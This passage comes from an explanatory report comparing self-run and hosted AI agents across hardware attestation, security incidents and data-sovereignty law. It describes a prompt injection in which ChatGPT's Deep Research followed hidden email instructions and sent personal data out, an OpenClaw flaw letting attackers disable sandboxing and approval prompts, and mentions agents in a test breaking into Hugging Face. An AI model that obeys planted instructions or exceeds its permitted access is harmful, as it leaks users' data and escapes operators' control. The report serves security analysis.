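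Ordinary updates won't fix this. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change how current processors encrypt memory. The version of SGX that Intel built for personal computers resisted such attacks better, but it protected only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel weakened the encryption so that servers could protect up to a terabyte, a capacity that large language models need. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences, concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is currently unrealistic.

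### Attacks by a host that never opens the server

Two results from 2026 are in some ways more troubling, because the attacker needs only software. Tom's Hardware reported in April on Fabricked, an attack that lets a malicious cloud company read and write the memory of a customer's virtual machine on AMD's server processors and forge the attestation report. It worked every time in the researchers' tests. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed how an attacker could extract the secret from which one generation of those processors, EPYC Milan, derives its attestation keys. Anyone with that secret could presumably sign a report for firmware the chip isn't running, and the retailer's version check in step three would then pass.

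AMD could not dismiss either attack as physical, because SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a host that controls the software on its own machines. Firmware updates can often fix flaws of this kind, and AMD sometimes fixes flaws it has not promised to fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers a separate flaw that let someone with physical access run their own code on AMD's security processor. AMD considered that attack outside its threat model too, but released updates in December 2025.

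### Checking who has the machine

After TEE.fail, services that had accepted any machine with a valid attestation report began checking where the machine was. Chuang and colleagues describe two approaches. A customer can check that the hardware is inside a recognised cloud company's data centre, or accept only specific processors it knows are in secure places. These checks concern how well the server is guarded, unlike export checks, which concern the country a chip is in.

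Both approaches reintroduce trust in the host, which confidential computing was supposed to reduce, but the retailer is still better off than it would be without attestation. It has to trust the cloud company to keep strangers and rogue technicians away from running servers, which large cloud companies are well placed to do. It does not have to trust every administrator with a password, and for most customers stolen passwords are a more likely threat than physical tampering. Customers should still insist on current firmware, since an old version may have a software flaw that gives the host access.

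A list of approved processors does much less for a developer whose closed weights are in a customer's building. The developer delivered the processor, so it is on the list, but the customer can take as long as it likes to open it in private. Tamper seals, surprise inspections and a contract with heavy penalties would all make tampering riskier for the customer. They would probably deter a bank that could lose its licence, but they might not deter a foreign intelligence service that controlled the building, and the developer could not get the weights back by cancelling the contract. Developers that sell models this way would be prudent to choose their customers as if the hardware protection could fail, and to keep their most capable models out of buildings whose owners they wouldn't trust with a copy.

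### A genuine program can still misbehave

Even a perfect attestation report would only identify the software. According to its primer, SEV-SNP protects the environment, "not the program running inside it". In *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, Amir (2026) reported in August that the researcher Drinor Selmanaj had found a flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute that let an attacker write files with the highest privileges and redirect telemetry, the operating data that the servers send out. A flaw in approved software doesn't change the measurement, so a phone would keep accepting the server until Apple withdrew the release. Apple's bounty programme worked in this case because an outsider looked for the flaw and was willing to report it.

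The measurement can cover an agent's harness and weights, but much of the agent's behaviour depends on emails, web pages and files that arrive later. Attestation therefore misses prompt injection. It also misses a backdoor planted in training, because a matching hash shows only that the weights are the expected ones. If the retailer's agent started deleting directories inside a confidential virtual machine, the attestation would help an investigator rule out altered software, but it would not stop the deletions.

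Hiding an agent's work from the machine's owner also hides it from anyone who might stop misuse. A service built like Apple's has no equivalent of the 30-day record that Anthropic keeps for its strongest models. A provider could put a misuse filter inside the protected machine and publish its code, so that customers could verify that only this filter sends reports out. Customers and the provider would then have to agree on what the filter reports, and the published code would also show attackers what to avoid.

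## Security incidents on self-run and hosted systems

Attackers often get in through flaws or careless settings in genuine software, which attestation does not catch. The company running a hosted system can fix these problems for all its users, while each operator of a self-run system has to fix its own.

The table compares five cases from 2025 and 2026. SharePoint, Microsoft's program for storing and sharing documents, allows an unusually direct comparison because it comes in both self-run and hosted versions, though it is not an AI agent.

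| Incident | What failed | Who could fix it | How many it hit | How long repair took | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, 2026 (self-run) | Users' network settings | Each user | Tens of thousands exposed, victims unknown | Months; many were still open in May | Companies that scan the internet |
| OpenClaw takeover flaw, January 2026 (self-run) | The control panel could send its access token to an attacker | The project wrote a fix and each user had to install it | Unknown | The fix came out before the details, but many users were slow to install it | Outside researchers |
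| SharePoint attacks, July 2025 (self-run version only) | Flaws that Microsoft had only partly fixed | Microsoft wrote a fix; each owner had to install it and replace keys | 396 confirmed servers in 145 organisations | Days for the fix, longer for many owners | A security company |
| Drift token theft, August 2025 (hosted) | A supplier lost its customers' access tokens | The supplier, and the companies that accepted the tokens | Many customers at once | One step to revoke the tokens, then a clean-up by each customer | Customers mostly heard from suppliers |
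| ChatGPT's Deep Research, 2025 (hosted) | The agent followed instructions hidden in an email | OpenAI | One test mailbox | One fix covered every user | Outside researchers |

### OpenClaw on the open internet

OpenClaw, the agent whose public registry filled with malicious skills in early 2026, is only partly self-run. The user installs the harness on a machine of their choice, which usually also holds the tools, credentials and session history. The harness generally reaches a provider's model over the network. The user gives instructions through a chat app or a control panel, which is a web page served by the harness.

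*OpenClaw in the Wild*, a report by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 21,639 of these panels open to the public on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most of the panels required an access token before a visitor could do anything.

OpenClaw's documentation recommended reaching a remote panel through an encrypted tunnel. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study for the security company Bitsight, Cruz explains why so many users didn't. During installation, users choose where the program accepts connections from. Someone who wants to use the agent away from home picks the open setting, then gets an error when opening the panel from another computer, because OpenClaw treats only connections from its own machine as secure.

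Frustrated users then tended either to turn off the check in the settings or to put a relay program in front of the harness. Turning off the check left a password or token as the only barrier, and OpenClaw accepted a single letter as a password. With a relay, OpenClaw treated every connection as if it came from the machine itself, so the panel could end up with no authentication.

The scanning companies disagree about how much of this was the users' fault. Censys reports that OpenClaw listens only on its own machine by default. *Beyond the Hype*, by the security-rating company SecurityScorecard, reports that a new copy listens on every network connection by default. The installation question that Cruz describes may explain the difference, since the result would depend on how each person installed the program and what they answered.

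Many of the people with open panels did not have physical custody of the machines their agents ran on. Censys found at least 30% of the exposed copies on Alibaba Cloud machines, and SecurityScorecard put the share at 45%. Such scans usually miss an agent on a laptop behind a home router, so the exposed agents belonged largely to people who had rented a server for a few dollars a month and set it up themselves. The cloud company guarded the building and maintained the hardware, but it left the agent's settings to the customer, and those settings left the panels open.

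### From 21,639 to half a million

Later counts of exposed agents were much higher. Cruz and SecurityScorecard each scanned the internet in the days after the first count. The security newsletter CyberDesserts searched Censys' data at the end of March for *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). *Claw Chain* (2026), by the data security company Cyera, gives figures from two search engines for internet-connected machines. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, gives the highest count, which it takes from other people's checks.

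| Source | Date in 2026 | What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Pages titled with either of the program's two older names | 21,639 |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Every distinct copy seen on any day, on the usual port only | Over 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | February | Pages with a matching title | 24,034 |
| SecurityScorecard | February | Pages with a matching icon | 40,214 |
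| CyberDesserts, citing SecurityScorecard | February | The peak of that company's running count | 135,000 |
| CyberDesserts, from Censys data | 31 March | Copies that answered a probe | 63,070 |
| *ASTELD* | Late March | "Internet-facing" copies, as others reported them | Over 500,000 |
| Cyera | May | Public servers listed by the search engine Shodan | About 65,000 |
| Cyera | May | Public servers listed by the search engine ZoomEye | About 180,000 |

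Some of the increase was real growth. SecurityScorecard's head of threat research says in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* that exposure normally shrinks after a first scan, as owners install patches. OpenClaw's exposure grew because new users arrived faster than existing ones secured their machines.

The counting method matters at least as much. Cyera's two figures describe the same software at about the same time, and one is nearly three times the other. A scanner may look for a page title, an icon or a particular reply, and it may count addresses or copies of the program. The count also depends on the definition used. In late January, Modat, another scanning company, found 1,487 copies announcing themselves on a network but could reach the control panels of only 88.

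CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53% between the February peak and the end of March. This is doubtful because the two figures come from different companies' scanners, and that alone can produce a difference of this size. Some fall is plausible, since Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw in government agencies and state-run firms during March, and many operators had seen the security warnings by then. The half-million figure deserves the least weight because it is second-hand and no scan in the table comes near it. The scans support a figure in the tens of thousands throughout the spring, possibly above 100,000 at times.

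All of these figures count exposed systems, not confirmed break-ins. SecurityScorecard also lists 53,300 exposed copies that "correlate with prior breach activity", meaning that the organisation or address hosting the agent appears in records of earlier breaches. Those breaches may have had nothing to do with OpenClaw.

Flare, a company that monitors criminal forums, reports in *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* confirmed theft of keys and interception of messages, starting within 72 hours of OpenClaw's surge in popularity. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy server and saw the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried to trick the model, but the more skilled ones ignored it and targeted the software that controls it.

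### A takeover in one click

People who had kept their agents off the internet were vulnerable too. In January 2026 the security company depthfirst found a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, that let an attacker take over an agent by getting its owner to click a link. The flaw had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

OpenClaw's control panel keeps an access token in the user's web browser. The official advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026), reports that a crafted link could make the panel send this token to an attacker's server. The attack worked even if the agent accepted connections only from its own machine, because the owner's browser, running on that machine, made the connection. With the token, an attacker had the owner's authority over the agent. According to depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), this included the authority to turn off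 the sandbox and the prompts that ask a user to approve dangerous commands.

The project fixed the flaw quickly, releasing version 2026.1.29 on 29 January, three days before depthfirst published its account. A second researcher had also found the flaw independently. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), CISA rated the flaw's potential impact as "total" on 3 February but recorded only a proof of concept. Flare lists it among the flaws that attackers used.

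The best available estimate of how many people installed the fix relies on the program's name changes. It was called Clawdbot until 27 January, when it became Moltbot after Anthropic raised a trademark concern. It was renamed OpenClaw at about the same time as the fix came out. SecurityScorecard looked at 23,505 live control panels in February and found the name OpenClaw on only 22%. The other 78% were almost certainly running versions from before the fix.

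SecurityScorecard's other figures don't fit this one well. The same report lists 35.4% of deployments as vulnerable to takeover, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* cites an earlier company figure of 63%. The definitions probably differ. Even the lowest figure means that more than a third of the exposed agents had a serious known flaw after a free fix was available. These figures are also early, and nobody seems to have tracked the same machines long enough to see how many later got the fix.

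Cruz's daily scans showed that the number of Moltbot panels kept rising after the change to OpenClaw, which suggests that people were installing an outdated version from scratch. Cruz could not find out why.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, or about six a day. Most owners could not have read them all, so they had to install updates automatically or fall behind. Automatic updates carry the risk of installing a malicious release, such as LiteLLM's, but they were probably still the safer choice for software with this many vulnerabilities.

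Users' complaints suggest that permission mistakes caused more trouble than attacks on the model. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) identified 521 weaknesses from 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw. Access control accounted for 35% of them, exposed data or interfaces for 18%, and injection, including both traditional code injection and prompt injection, for 17%. However, users can only report what they notice, and a successful prompt injection is easy to miss.

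### The SharePoint attacks

OpenClaw's users were often hobbyists, so their security record may be a poor guide to how well a business would protect a system it runs itself. Most SharePoint servers belong to organisations with IT departments.

On 18 July 2025, the Dutch security company Eye Security noticed that attackers were breaking into SharePoint servers on a large scale. Its *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* dates the first confirmed wave to 17 July. Rapid7, another security company, dates the first attempts to 7 July, more than a week before the discovery. In a notice two days after the discovery, Microsoft (2025) told customers that there was still no patch.

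The patch followed within days. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) acknowledges that the regular July update had only partly addressed the flaws, so an owner who had installed every update on time could still have had an intruder. It also states that the flaws affected only servers that customers ran themselves, not SharePoint Online, the hosted version.

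The attackers had been stealing machine keys, the secrets a SharePoint server uses to recognise data it issued. Anyone with these keys could get back in even after the server's owner installed the patch, so owners also had to replace the keys and restart the web service, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. One group had been using the flaws to install ransomware since 18 July. Unit 42 advised anyone whose server had been open to the internet to assume that attackers had already broken in.

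This incident is unusual in having counts of both the victims and the servers examined. Eye Security's *SharePoint Attacks* (2025) reports a scan of more than 27,000 servers between 18 and 23 July, which found 396 compromised systems, about 1.5% of the servers, in 145 organisations and 41 countries. Governments had 30% of the infections and education had 13%. The true share of compromised servers was probably higher. DIVD (2025), a group of Dutch volunteers who worked with Eye Security, looked for the hidden programs that intruders leave behind, so its search would have missed an intruder who copied the keys and left nothing.

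Many victims learned of the break-in from DIVD, which traced the owners of compromised servers and notified them directly or through intermediaries. These organisations had physical custody of the machines, or at least rented them, and could have examined every log and process, but such access is of little use unless somebody monitors the machines.

Customers of the hosted version, SharePoint Online, did not have to do anything. SMU (2025), a university in Texas, told its staff and students that they could "breathe easy" because it used the hosted version, and credited Microsoft's patching and monitoring. But Microsoft said that the flaws did not apply to SharePoint Online. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of fast repairs by hosts than SMU suggests, because Microsoft had nothing to repair. The two products share a name but differ in the part that contained the flaws, and a flaw in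 the hosted version could just as easily have left the self-run servers unaffected.

### Hosted agents as a way in

In August 2025, attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift, a hosted chat agent, to copy data from many companies' accounts on Salesforce, a hosted database of customer records. Companies put Drift, made by Salesloft, on their websites to answer visitors and pass on sales leads. To do that, Drift held tokens for their other systems, in particular Salesforce. The victims included Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products.

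The weakness was that one supplier kept working credentials for a great many other businesses in one place. The theft didn't require the affected companies to make a mistake on their own machines, or a flaw in Salesforce, which was accepting genuine tokens. An operator that keeps an agent's credentials in its own secrets manager, as the November version of Claude Managed Agents allows, would not lose them in a theft of this kind.

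Salesloft and Salesforce then revoked the tokens, which cut off that route into every customer's records at once. No single step could do the same for OpenClaw or the self-run version of SharePoint. The attackers had searched the copied records for passwords and keys that people had pasted into them, so each Salesloft customer still had to find and replace any that were exposed.

An attacker may be able to get a user's data from a hosted agent without breaking into the host. In 2025, researchers at the security company Radware connected a test mailbox to Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers information and writes reports, and sent the mailbox an email containing hidden instructions. When asked to go through the mailbox, the agent also followed those instructions and sent personal details to the researchers' server. The data left from OpenAI's machines, so a firewall at the user's company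 would not have detected the transfer. OpenAI fixed the problem for all its users, who did not have to install anything. The same email could have worked on a self-run harness, but its operator could have blocked or at least recorded the outgoing connection.

A developer can have custody of its agents and still fail to contain them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident (METR, August 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

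### An illustrative example: one host or a thousand operators

The Drift theft hit many companies through one supplier, while attackers may break into self-run systems one at a time. A hypothetical example with simple numbers helps separate the average harm from the worst case.

Suppose 1,000 retailers use the same kind of agent. If one host runs it for all of them, the host has a 1% chance of a breach each year, and a breach affects all 1,000 retailers. If the retailers run it themselves, each has a 5% chance a year, because they have less time and skill for security than the host.

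| | One host | 1,000 separate operators |
|---|---|---|
| Expected victims per year | 1% × 1,000 = 10 | 5% × 1,000 = 50 |
| A typical year | None | Between about 36 and 64 |
| A very bad year | 1,000 | Around 70, if the breaches are unrelated |

On average, the host has a fifth as many victims as the separate operators. It has none in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 in the remaining year. The separate operators have victims every year, usually close to 50, because a thousand unrelated risks largely even out.

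On these numbers, a single retailer has a fairly easy choice in favor of the host, since its own risk is 1% with the host and 5% without. It has little reason to care whether the other 999 are hit at the same time. An insurer that covers all 1,000 does care, and so does a government if the customers are hospitals. Either might accept a higher average risk to avoid an incident that hits every customer at once.

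That trade-off depends on the breaches being unrelated, but operators who run the same software share its flaws. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that attackers exploit a flaw in the shared harness before 600 of the operators have patched it. This adds about 12 expected victims a year, for a total of around 62. Such an attack would be more than half the size of a breach at the host, and twice as likely. Organizations that ran their own SharePoint servers were in this position, as were people running old versions of OpenClaw.

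Splitting the customers among several hosts does more to limit the damage. With ten hosts of 100 customers each and the same 1% risk, the expected number of victims is still 10, but one breach reaches at most 100 customers. This works only if the hosts do not all depend on the same supplier. If all ten connected to the same chat agent, a theft like the one at Drift could reach the customers of every host.

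These results depend on the assumed percentages. A host with the records of 1,000 retailers is a much more valuable target than any one of them, so it has to keep its risk at 1% against better attackers. The 5% is an average over careful and careless operators. A retailer with a good security team might have a risk of 0.5%, and moving to the host would then double it.

### Why incident counts are not rates

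It would be useful to replace these invented percentages with real ones, but the published incidents don't allow it.

Calculating an incident rate requires knowing how many systems could have been hit. Nobody knows how many copies of OpenClaw exist, since the scans miss those behind routers and on private networks. Eye Security's 1.5% is a share of a known total, but it covers one week of one campaign and only servers that a scanner could reach, so it should not be treated as a yearly risk for self-run software in general. Hosts know how many customers they have and how many breaches they have discovered, but they seldom publish both numbers together.

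Many victims also never appear in any count. A person whose home agent leaks its keys may not notice, and has no duty to tell anyone. A host with business customers is usually required by contract and by law to notify them, and a breach at a well-known company makes the news. A hundred small break-ins at self-run systems can therefore attract less attention than one at a host. Counts can also miss more of the hosted incidents, because outsiders can scan self-run servers for signs of an intruder but cannot scan inside a provider's data centre. Without Eye Security's scan, the public count for SharePoint might have been much lower than 396.

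Even with complete reporting, the users of self-run and hosted systems would differ. Somebody who follows a video to put OpenClaw on a cheap rented server would probably make mistakes with a hosted agent too, such as giving it access to every account they own. Some organisations run their own systems because they hold secrets that foreign governments want, and attackers would pursue them wherever they kept their data. Governments may make up a large share of SharePoint's victims as much for this reason as because of any weakness in how they run servers. A fair comparison would need similar organisations with similar data, some self-hosting and some not. The SharePoint case only compares two versions of one product with different customers.

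The number of incidents also depends on the unit counted, so an advocate of either self-run or hosted systems can choose a unit that makes the other look worse. The Drift theft is one incident or many, depending on whether one counts the supplier or its customers. The SharePoint campaign can be counted as one campaign, 145 organisations or 396 servers.

A retailer deciding where to run its agent can learn more from its own records than from news reports about security incidents. It can check how long it took to install the last few urgent updates, whether anybody replaced the keys afterwards, and who would have noticed an intruder on a Saturday night. If the latest update took three weeks, the retailer's risk is probably closer to that of a carelessly run system. It can ask a host the same questions, and also ask which other companies hold tokens for the accounts of the host's customers.

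## Data sovereignty law: location, ownership and who can demand records

Even a host that keeps out every intruder may have to give its customers' records to a court, the police or an intelligence agency. "Data sovereignty" usually means being able to decide which country's authorities can make such demands. Cloud companies use the phrase for several products, some of which guarantee little more than the data centre's location.

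Who can demand a record depends on where it is, which company can retrieve it, and which courts can compel that company. The record, the company and the courts may be in three different countries. privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), by a Canadian lawyer who helps companies respond to police requests, distinguishes search warrants from production orders. A search warrant lets police enter a place, so the judge needs authority over that place. A judge in Ontario cannot send Canadian police to search an office in Paris. A production order requires a company to hand over records it controls, which can generally be anywhere as long as the judge has authority over the company.

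Keeping an agent's records in France protects them from a foreign search, but much less from a foreign order to the company that stores them.

### The CLOUD Act

The best-known law on such orders is the American CLOUD Act of March 2018. Microsoft had refused to hand over a customer's emails from a data centre in Ireland, arguing that an American warrant had no force there. The dispute had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled the question by passing the Act. A provider of communication or remote computing services must now preserve or disclose records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States (FindLaw, *18 U.S.C. § 2713*). Swire (2020) explains in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* that this test replaces location as the deciding factor.

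"Control" is the widest of the three terms. In civil cases, some American courts have required a legal right to obtain the record, while others have accepted a practical ability to get it. An American company with a data centre in Frankfurt would normally meet both tests, because staff at its headquarters can retrieve a customer's files or tell the German subsidiary to.

The test might also cover storage that belongs to the customer. If Anthropic has a right to read the safety data that its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards store in a customer's cloud, a court could decide that Anthropic controls that data.

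The Act is narrower than many of its critics suggest. It extended the reach of existing orders rather than creating a new kind. To get the content of messages or files, prosecutors generally still need a warrant, which a judge issues only on probable cause that the content is evidence of a crime. A European cloud company could also receive the same order if it does enough business in the United States.

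Under a separate power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), American intelligence agencies can make American technology companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A secret court approves the programme for a year at a time and does not examine each target. Rijo (2026) reports in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* that the court last renewed the programme on 17 March 2026 and that its ruling was still secret in late November, although a senator says the court "found major compliance problems". Congress is now considering whether to renew the law itself. A hospital or ministry that worries about spying has more reason to fear Section 702 than the CLOUD Act, because no judge has to find evidence of a crime before an agency collects a particular person's messages.

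American authorities can also require a provider to keep records it already has before they obtain a court order. Under a provision in the same chapter as the CLOUD Act's test, the provider must keep them for 90 days when an agency asks, and for another 90 days if the agency asks again. A provider that normally deletes an AI agent's prompts after 30 days could therefore still have them half a year later.

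### Article 48 and the Data Act

European law discourages companies from obeying such orders directly. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign order to hand over personal data (information about an identifiable person) has force in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Under such a treaty, American prosecutors send their request to the French authorities, who can get an order from a French judge.

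Article 48 leaves the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad in place, so it is not a complete ban. But those grounds are narrow, and a company that hands over data without meeting one of them risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, in force since September 2025, does something similar for non-personal data, such as a hospital's purchasing records or the source code of its software. Cloud companies must take technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign governments from getting this data when European law forbids it. If no treaty applies, a company may comply with a foreign order only under certain conditions, such as that the order is specific and that a foreign court can review the company's objection. The company must then hand over as little as it can, and tell the customer first unless that would undermine a criminal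 investigation.

A provider can cite European laws that restrict disclosure in its defense in an American court, but those laws do not bind the judge. American courts sometimes weigh a foreign law against the needs of the case, a practice called comity. If the judge still orders disclosure, the provider has to break either American or European law.

The GDPR also restricts transfers that nobody has demanded. An operator in the EU needs a legal basis to send personal data to an American company, even if the data is only a few lines of a patient's file in a call to a model.

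### What the cloud companies told French lawmakers

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry questioned Anton Carniaux, legal director of Microsoft France, under oath. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without explicit authorisation. "No, I cannot guarantee that," he replied, according to it-daily's *Legal Director confirmed*. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

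Eleven months later, an inquiry by the lower house questioned Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google together, again under oath. Its chair, Philippe Latombe, said the three companies have 70% of the European cloud market. The table summarises their answers, as given in the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026).

| Company | What it said about handing data to American authorities | What remains unclear |
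|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Never any data from a European public administration; one case involving a private company in three years | What it would do after losing every appeal |
| AWS | No data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States, counting secret requests | Whether this would still be true if AWS could read the data |
| Google | It cooperates with judges in every country where it operates; it can report FISA requests only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500 | How many of its foreign business customers such requests affect |

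Cyrielle Chatelain, who led the inquiry's questioning, asked repeatedly whether the companies would have to hand over French data if an American judge upheld the demand. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, said Microsoft contests such demands in court and offered a fuller answer in writing. Chatelain took the lack of a yes or no as a yes, which is surely correct under American law. Latombe doubted the exact counts of requests, because some come with secrecy orders. He said that if the companies were right, the CLOUD Act and FISA would serve no purpose.

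The sworn figures are fairly good evidence that American prosecutors rarely get foreign business data from these companies. They are weaker evidence about intelligence agencies, because secrecy rules limit what a company may disclose and its French staff may not know about every request. Google's representative said that its French teams had no figures more precise than the published ranges.

French authorities ask Google for data far more often than that. The company receives nearly 15,000 judicial and administrative requests a year in France and answers about 80% of them. The requests cover all its services and probably concern mostly private accounts, so they are a poor guide to a business customer's risk. They do show that a French user's data is much more likely to go to the French police than someone following a debate about American law would expect.

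AWS and Microsoft also argued that they cannot hand over data they cannot read. AWS builds its servers so that its own staff have no access to customers' data, and Microsoft pointed to customers who keep the encryption keys themselves. This defence is strong for stored files but much weaker for a hosted agent, because the model needs readable text and a provider that stores the session history usually has a readable copy of whatever the agent processed. Running the model under confidential computing could partly solve this, if the provider also deletes the text afterwards.

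### The Canadian order to OVHcloud

In April 2024 an Ontario court ordered the French company OVHcloud and its Canadian subsidiary to produce data for a national security investigation by Canada's federal police. The police wanted subscriber details and metadata, but not message content, for four internet addresses whose servers were in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud describes itself as Europe's leading cloud provider, and a customer who wants to avoid American companies might choose it.

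The French parent objected that it had no operations in Canada, that the subsidiary did not control the data, and that a French "blocking statute" prohibited disclosure. France offered to speed up a treaty request. According to privacylawyer.ca, the court upheld the order. It found that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, partly because OVHcloud's website describes a single global business with data centres there. The court accepted that the blocking statute applied but saw little risk of prosecution, because France seldom enforces it.

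privacylawyer.ca's strongest criticism concerns control. A parent company can usually give orders to its subsidiary, but the subsidiary has no such power over the parent. The court relied partly on an earlier case in which the Canadian subsidiary had supplied subscriber information for an internet address hosted in Germany. OVHcloud replied that the foreign affiliate had cooperated voluntarily, which does not show that the subsidiary could have insisted. On the court's reasoning, a subsidiary that helps the police once could weaken its position the next time.

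Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, describes the usual procedure differently. He says a Canadian production order has no force abroad, so Google in California need not comply and police have to use a treaty. The law is unsettled, but OVHcloud (2026) announced on 31 July that Canada had charged both companies with failing to comply and with obstruction of justice. They are contesting the charges, and OVHcloud says France would process a treaty request within weeks.

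OVHcloud's custody of the servers matters because Canadian police cannot get the data unless OVHcloud or the French authorities cooperate. But a company with staff and buildings in Canada can face serious consequences for refusing. A customer who wants protection from foreign orders should therefore ask where a provider does business as well as where it has its headquarters.

Other governments have similar powers. *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act*, by the Canadian law firm Osler, cites a British law on overseas production orders and the EU's e-Evidence Regulation. The EU rules let a court in one member state order a cloud company in another to produce data, wherever the company stores it. Europe would therefore find it hard to argue that the location of data should be decisive.

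### The EU–US data framework in late 2026

Many European operators that send personal data to American companies rely on the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The European Commission accepted in 2023 that companies participating in the framework protect personal data well enough. The EU's highest court struck down both earlier versions, largely because of American surveillance law. The current one was still in force in November 2026 and had more than 3,700 participants, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

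The EU-US Data Privacy Framework faces two legal threats. One is a challenge from Latombe, the deputy who chaired the French hearing. He objects to bulk data collection by American agencies and argues that the American body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance is not independent. The EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*), and his appeal is pending.

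The other threat comes from *Trump v. Slaughter*, the 29 June 2026 ruling in which the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that American companies make under the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. The privacy group noyb counts 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision, and declared in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the framework had collapsed. Max Schrems, who brought the cases against the earlier versions, was drafting a new complaint in August.

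noyb has a serious argument, but it is wrong to say that the framework has already collapsed. It remains valid until the Commission withdraws it or the EU's highest court annuls it. Europe's data protection authorities asked the Commission in July to review it. In November a Commission official said that an assessment was under way, and that the American ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework and not government access to data.

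Operators can also use standard contractual clauses, which are terms approved by the European Commission. These do not depend on the FTC in the same way, so they might survive a decision based only on the FTC's independence. A decision about American surveillance would be a greater threat, because an operator using the clauses must consider whether the law in the receiving country undermines them. A hospital would be wise to put the clauses in its contract now and find out how long moving its agent to a European model would take.

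The framework covers transfers to participating companies, but it does not stop an American court from ordering one of them to produce data it stores in Paris.

### Clouds that foreign owners do not control

France addresses control more directly than most countries. Its cybersecurity agency, Anssi, awards a certificate called SecNumCloud, which requires protection from foreign law as well as good security. Google's representative told the French inquiry that Google itself could never qualify, because its nationality and capital are American.

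American technology can still qualify if somebody else runs it. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, sells a cloud service based on Google's software. Google has an observer's seat but no vote or veto. The service received the certificate in December 2025 for infrastructure, platforms and containers, but not for finished software services. A hospital could therefore install an open-weight agent on S3NS's certified machines, but a ready-made agent service would probably need its own approval. Orange and Capgemini have set up a similar company, Bleu, which uses Microsoft's technology.

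Google should have no records from S3NS to hand over under an American order, because Thales holds the machines and controls access to them. But Thales still depends on Google for software, so S3NS offers less protection against losing Google as a supplier than against demands for records.

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with staff, equipment and management in the EU. AWS says the cloud could keep running if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. But Amazon still owns it, so an American court could find that Amazon controls the data and order the company to hand it over. Technical barriers might make that order impossible to carry out, but customers would then be relying on barriers built by the same company that is legally required to obey the order.

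EU governments argued for years over whether a common cloud certificate should include ownership rules like France's. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would create four levels of sovereignty assurance and set rules for public bodies that buy cloud services. *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a European Parliament briefing updated on 18 November, still described it as a proposal.

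Writing for CCIA, the trade association that supported Anthropic in court, Peters (2026) attacked the plan in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*. Google belongs to CCIA and told the French inquiry that the association's positions partly reflect its own. By contrast, *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, by Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026), concludes that the plan would probably preserve the status quo, partly because a test based on "the preservation of public order" would exclude public-sector work from some of the protection. If that reading is right, the strongest rules might not apply to a public hospital's agent.

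### Chat logs in other people's lawsuits

Private litigants can demand records too. In The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over logs as evidence. The users whose conversations were in the logs were not parties to the case.

A provider's promise to delete data generally has an exception for legal obligations, as Anthropic's does, so a better contract can't remove this risk. An operator can reduce it by leaving less data with the provider. A provider that stores no prompts has no archive for a litigant to request, although a court might order it to start keeping prompts.

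### A French hospital's agent

In a hypothetical case, a public hospital in Lyon uses an agent that opens a patient's file, reads the test results and drafts a discharge letter for a doctor to check. American prosecutors investigating insurance fraud want to know what the agent read and wrote about one patient, who lives in Texas. The hospital does no business in the United States. The agent's model comes from an American provider, except in the open-weight arrangement.

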